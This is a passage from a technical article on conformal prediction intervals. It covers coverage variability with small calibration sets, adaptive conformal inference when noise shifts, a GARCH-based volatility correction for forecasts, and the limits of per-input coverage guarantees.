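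Kato, Tax and Loog (2024), in *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity*, measured this effect on small datasets. They drew 100 to 1,000 observations, used a fifth of them for calibration, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They compared three ways of scoring an error: its size, its size divided by a second model's prediction of it, and the observation's distance outside limits from quantile regression. Average coverage met or came close to the target in every setting, so the methods differed mainly in width. The table shows average widths of nominal 95% intervals for a curve with one input.

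| Model and score | Constant noise | Noise that varies with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, plain error | 1.26 | 5.69 |
| Gaussian process, error divided by predicted size | 1.29 | 4.50 |
| Neural network, plain error | 1.24 | 5.65 |
| Neural network, error divided by predicted size | 1.76 | 15.15 |
| Quantile regression | 3.39 | 5.41 |

With constant noise, intervals built from the true curve and the true noise would be 1.18 wide, so the plain error does almost as well as possible. When the noise varies, a noise model makes the Gaussian process's intervals 21% narrower. The neural network's figure of 15.15 comes from a few runs that went badly wrong. With 100 observations, its average width was 110, but only 5.1 without the most extreme 11% of runs. A small change in the training data could ruin the second model's predictions of error size, and Kato and colleagues could not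 tell in advance when this would happen. They found no score that was best throughout, and more data did not always make the intervals narrower.

### Coverage for one calibration set

These experiments average over 100 repetitions, but a user has one calibration set. If its errors are small by chance, the multiplier is too low for every later prediction. For independent data, the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a result that *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits to Vladimir Vovk (2012). The parameters are k and n + 1 − k, where k is the rank of the chosen error. For nominal 95% intervals, this gives the following spread.

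| Calibration points | Standard deviation of coverage | One calibration set in ten gives coverage below |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 88.6% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 92.1% |
| 199 | 1.5 points | 93.0% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 94.1% |

Later calculations are less reassuring than the 2024 experiments, whose calibration sets had at most 200 points. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 100 calibration points and a nominal 90%, around 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90% and around 10% give coverage below 86%. They propose instead to guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the user's own calibration set gives at least a chosen coverage, much like a tolerance interval. For at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence from 100 points, the analyst takes the 96th smallest error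 instead of the 91st. Average coverage rises to 95%, and for normal errors the intervals are about a fifth wider.

Wang and colleagues reduce the spread in coverage without aiming for higher coverage, by reweighting the calibration points to match a known population average, such as the share of borrowers with low credit scores. The gain depends on how closely that characteristic relates to misses. For the simulated instrument, knowing that exactly half of all days are noisy would cut the variance of coverage by only about 5%. Where neither aiming for higher coverage nor reweighting is enough, the analyst needs more data. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) cites evidence that 1,000 calibration points often suffice. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) note in *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory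 in medical applications* that sets that large are often infeasible in medicine.

### Noise that changes after fitting

Calibration errors reflect the noise level when the analyst collected them. If the noise then rises, new observations are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, and the intervals from both repairs undercover.

*Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (Ahmad, November 2026) shows by how much in a simulation of software companies whose capabilities, such as recovering from failures, drift from week to week. A drift-plus-noise model forecasts each company's next measurement, using a noise variance estimated from separate calibration data and then held fixed. In some runs, the standard deviation of the measurement noise rises by a factor of 1.8 in week 80. The table's last two columns are for those runs. All figures cover weeks 64 to 103 and are for nominal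 90% intervals.

| Interval | Coverage, stable noise | Coverage, noise rises | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, old noise variance | 89.7% | 75.4% | 1.09 | 2.45 |
| Conformal, last 32 errors | 91.1% | 83.5% | 1.35 | 2.19 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 91.1% | 84.1% | 1.39 | 2.19 |
| Adapted PID controller | 91.0% | 83.5% | 1.35 | 2.19 |

The 75.4% includes 16 weeks before the change. If coverage in those weeks was the same as with stable noise, then coverage after the change was about 66%, close to what the coverage formula gives for the old variance. Under the same assumption, the adaptive method covered about 79% after the change, still 11 points below the 90% target.

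Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021. It replaces the fixed miss rate α, here 10%, with a working rate α_t that changes after every observation:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the observation fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 5.5%. The next interval is therefore built at the 94.5% level, and with 32 past errors it uses the largest error instead of the 30th smallest. Each hit raises the rate by 0.5 percentage points, so nine hits cancel one miss. The interval keeps widening only while misses come more often than one in ten.

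Ahmad used γ = 0.005, at which the method moves from the 30th to the 31st smallest error only after three misses in a row. This explains why it gained so little over using the last 32 errors. Those 32 errors also still included some from before the change 24 weeks after it. The PID controller, which adjusts the width directly in response to the accumulated excess of misses, did no better here.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) sets out a long-run guarantee for the adaptive rule that holds for any sequence of data, even if the noise keeps changing. When the working rate falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite, so the next observation cannot miss and the rate rises. When the rate goes above one, the interval is empty, so a miss is certain and the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1, and the overall miss rate after T observations is within (0.9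 + γ)/(γT) of the target 10%. This bound reaches one percentage point after 18,100 observations with γ = 0.005 and after 1,900 with γ = 0.05, but the larger γ makes the widths fluctuate more. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) describes some later versions that avoid choosing a single step size γ by running several at once and weighting them by their recent performance.

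The guarantee holds only over the long run. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that adapting to unknown changes means losing the guarantee at each step. The rule also widens intervals when they should be shifted instead. In an example from *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a series jumps to a new level and the forecasts become about 4 units too low, with errors that scatter by about 1 unit. The adaptive method reaches 90% coverage with intervals 8.7 units wide on average, while intervals shifted to the new level would need a width of about 3.4 units.

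### Using the size of a miss

Adaptive conformal inference reacts in the same way to a near miss and an enormous one. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, published in October, use the size as well. They divide each past forecast error by the standard deviation that the forecaster gave, and fit a GARCH model to the results. This is a standard model in finance for noise whose variance changes over time. In its simplest form, the correction to the next variance is

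s²_{t+1} = ω + a e²_t + b s²_t

where e_t is the latest standardised error and s²_t the previous correction. Suppose ω = 0.05, a = 0.15, b = 0.8 and the previous correction is 1. After an error of 1.5, just outside an 80% interval, the next interval is 9% wider. After an error of 4 it is 80% wider.

The experiments applied the method to three pretrained forecasting networks and four real series. They measured overall coverage and the root-mean-square gap between the nominal 80% and the coverage in every run of 100 consecutive forecasts. The table gives results for TimesFM 2.5, an older version of Google's network, at one to four steps ahead.

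| Series | Coverage: TimesFM alone | Adaptive conformal | Volatility-corrected | Local gap: TimesFM alone | Adaptive conformal | Volatility-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 78.2% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 7.3 points | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| Colorado River flow | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 9.4 points | 19.2 | 6.2 |
| Electricity demand | 72.1% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 10.3 points | 16.1 | 4.8 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 75.9% | 77.3% | 78.3% | 8.9 points | 16.0 | 6.3 |

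On the river series, all three methods had nearly perfect average coverage, but the adaptive intervals' coverage was typically off by 19 points over any 100 forecasts. If coverage were always 80% and misses were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points, so the corrected intervals come close to the best possible result. The corrected intervals were also narrower there, with a median width of 761 cubic feet per second, compared with 1,205 for the adaptive method. On the bike series, they were wider than both alternatives.

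Cho and Matteson tried other step sizes for adaptive conformal inference, but none consistently closed the gap. Their own method lacks the conformal guarantee because it relies on the GARCH model and an assumed error distribution. Its advantage shrinks at longer horizons, where GARCH forecasts return to the average variance. For 95% intervals at the longest horizons on the river series, adaptive conformal inference was competitive with it.

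### Coverage for the single forecast

A patient wants to know whether the interval is right for people like them, but 95% coverage averaged over all patients may hide a group for which coverage is much lower. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) gives the example of a robot whose own predictions are bad, which other robots' precise predictions do not help.

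No method can fully remove this objection. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that exact coverage at every input is impossible without assumptions about the data. If an input such as blood pressure is continuous, the calibration set will almost never contain the next patient's exact value. The data cannot rule out that outcomes at that value are very different from those nearby, so only a uselessly wide interval can guarantee coverage there.

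Weaker guarantees are possible. If an interval misses 0.5% of all observations, then any group that makes up at least a tenth of them has a miss rate of at most 5%, even if we never identify the group. This requires at least 199 calibration points, and for normal errors the intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

Groups that the analyst can name in advance are easier to protect, because each can have its own calibration set. If the analyst of the simulated instrument knows which days will be noisy, the 20 held-out days supply about 100 readings from noisy days and 100 from the others, enough to give each group its own multiplier. Each group needs at least 19 points, and its coverage depends on the size of its own calibration set, not the size of the full set.

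*Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, argues that the average guarantee should not count as a disadvantage, because the quality of the intervals depends on the underlying model. A good model gives near-optimal intervals, and a bad one still gives the right average coverage. An interval from a fully specified noise model guarantees coverage at each input only if that noise model is right, and conformal calibration limits the damage if it is wrong. But average coverage does not help the patient whose group the model gets wrong, so the noise model still needs work after calibration.

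Some recent methods try to even out coverage across inputs within the conformal procedure. In *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) do this by training a transformation of the errors, while keeping the exact average coverage guarantee. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides open-source software for measuring how uneven coverage remains and compares several conformal methods on real data.
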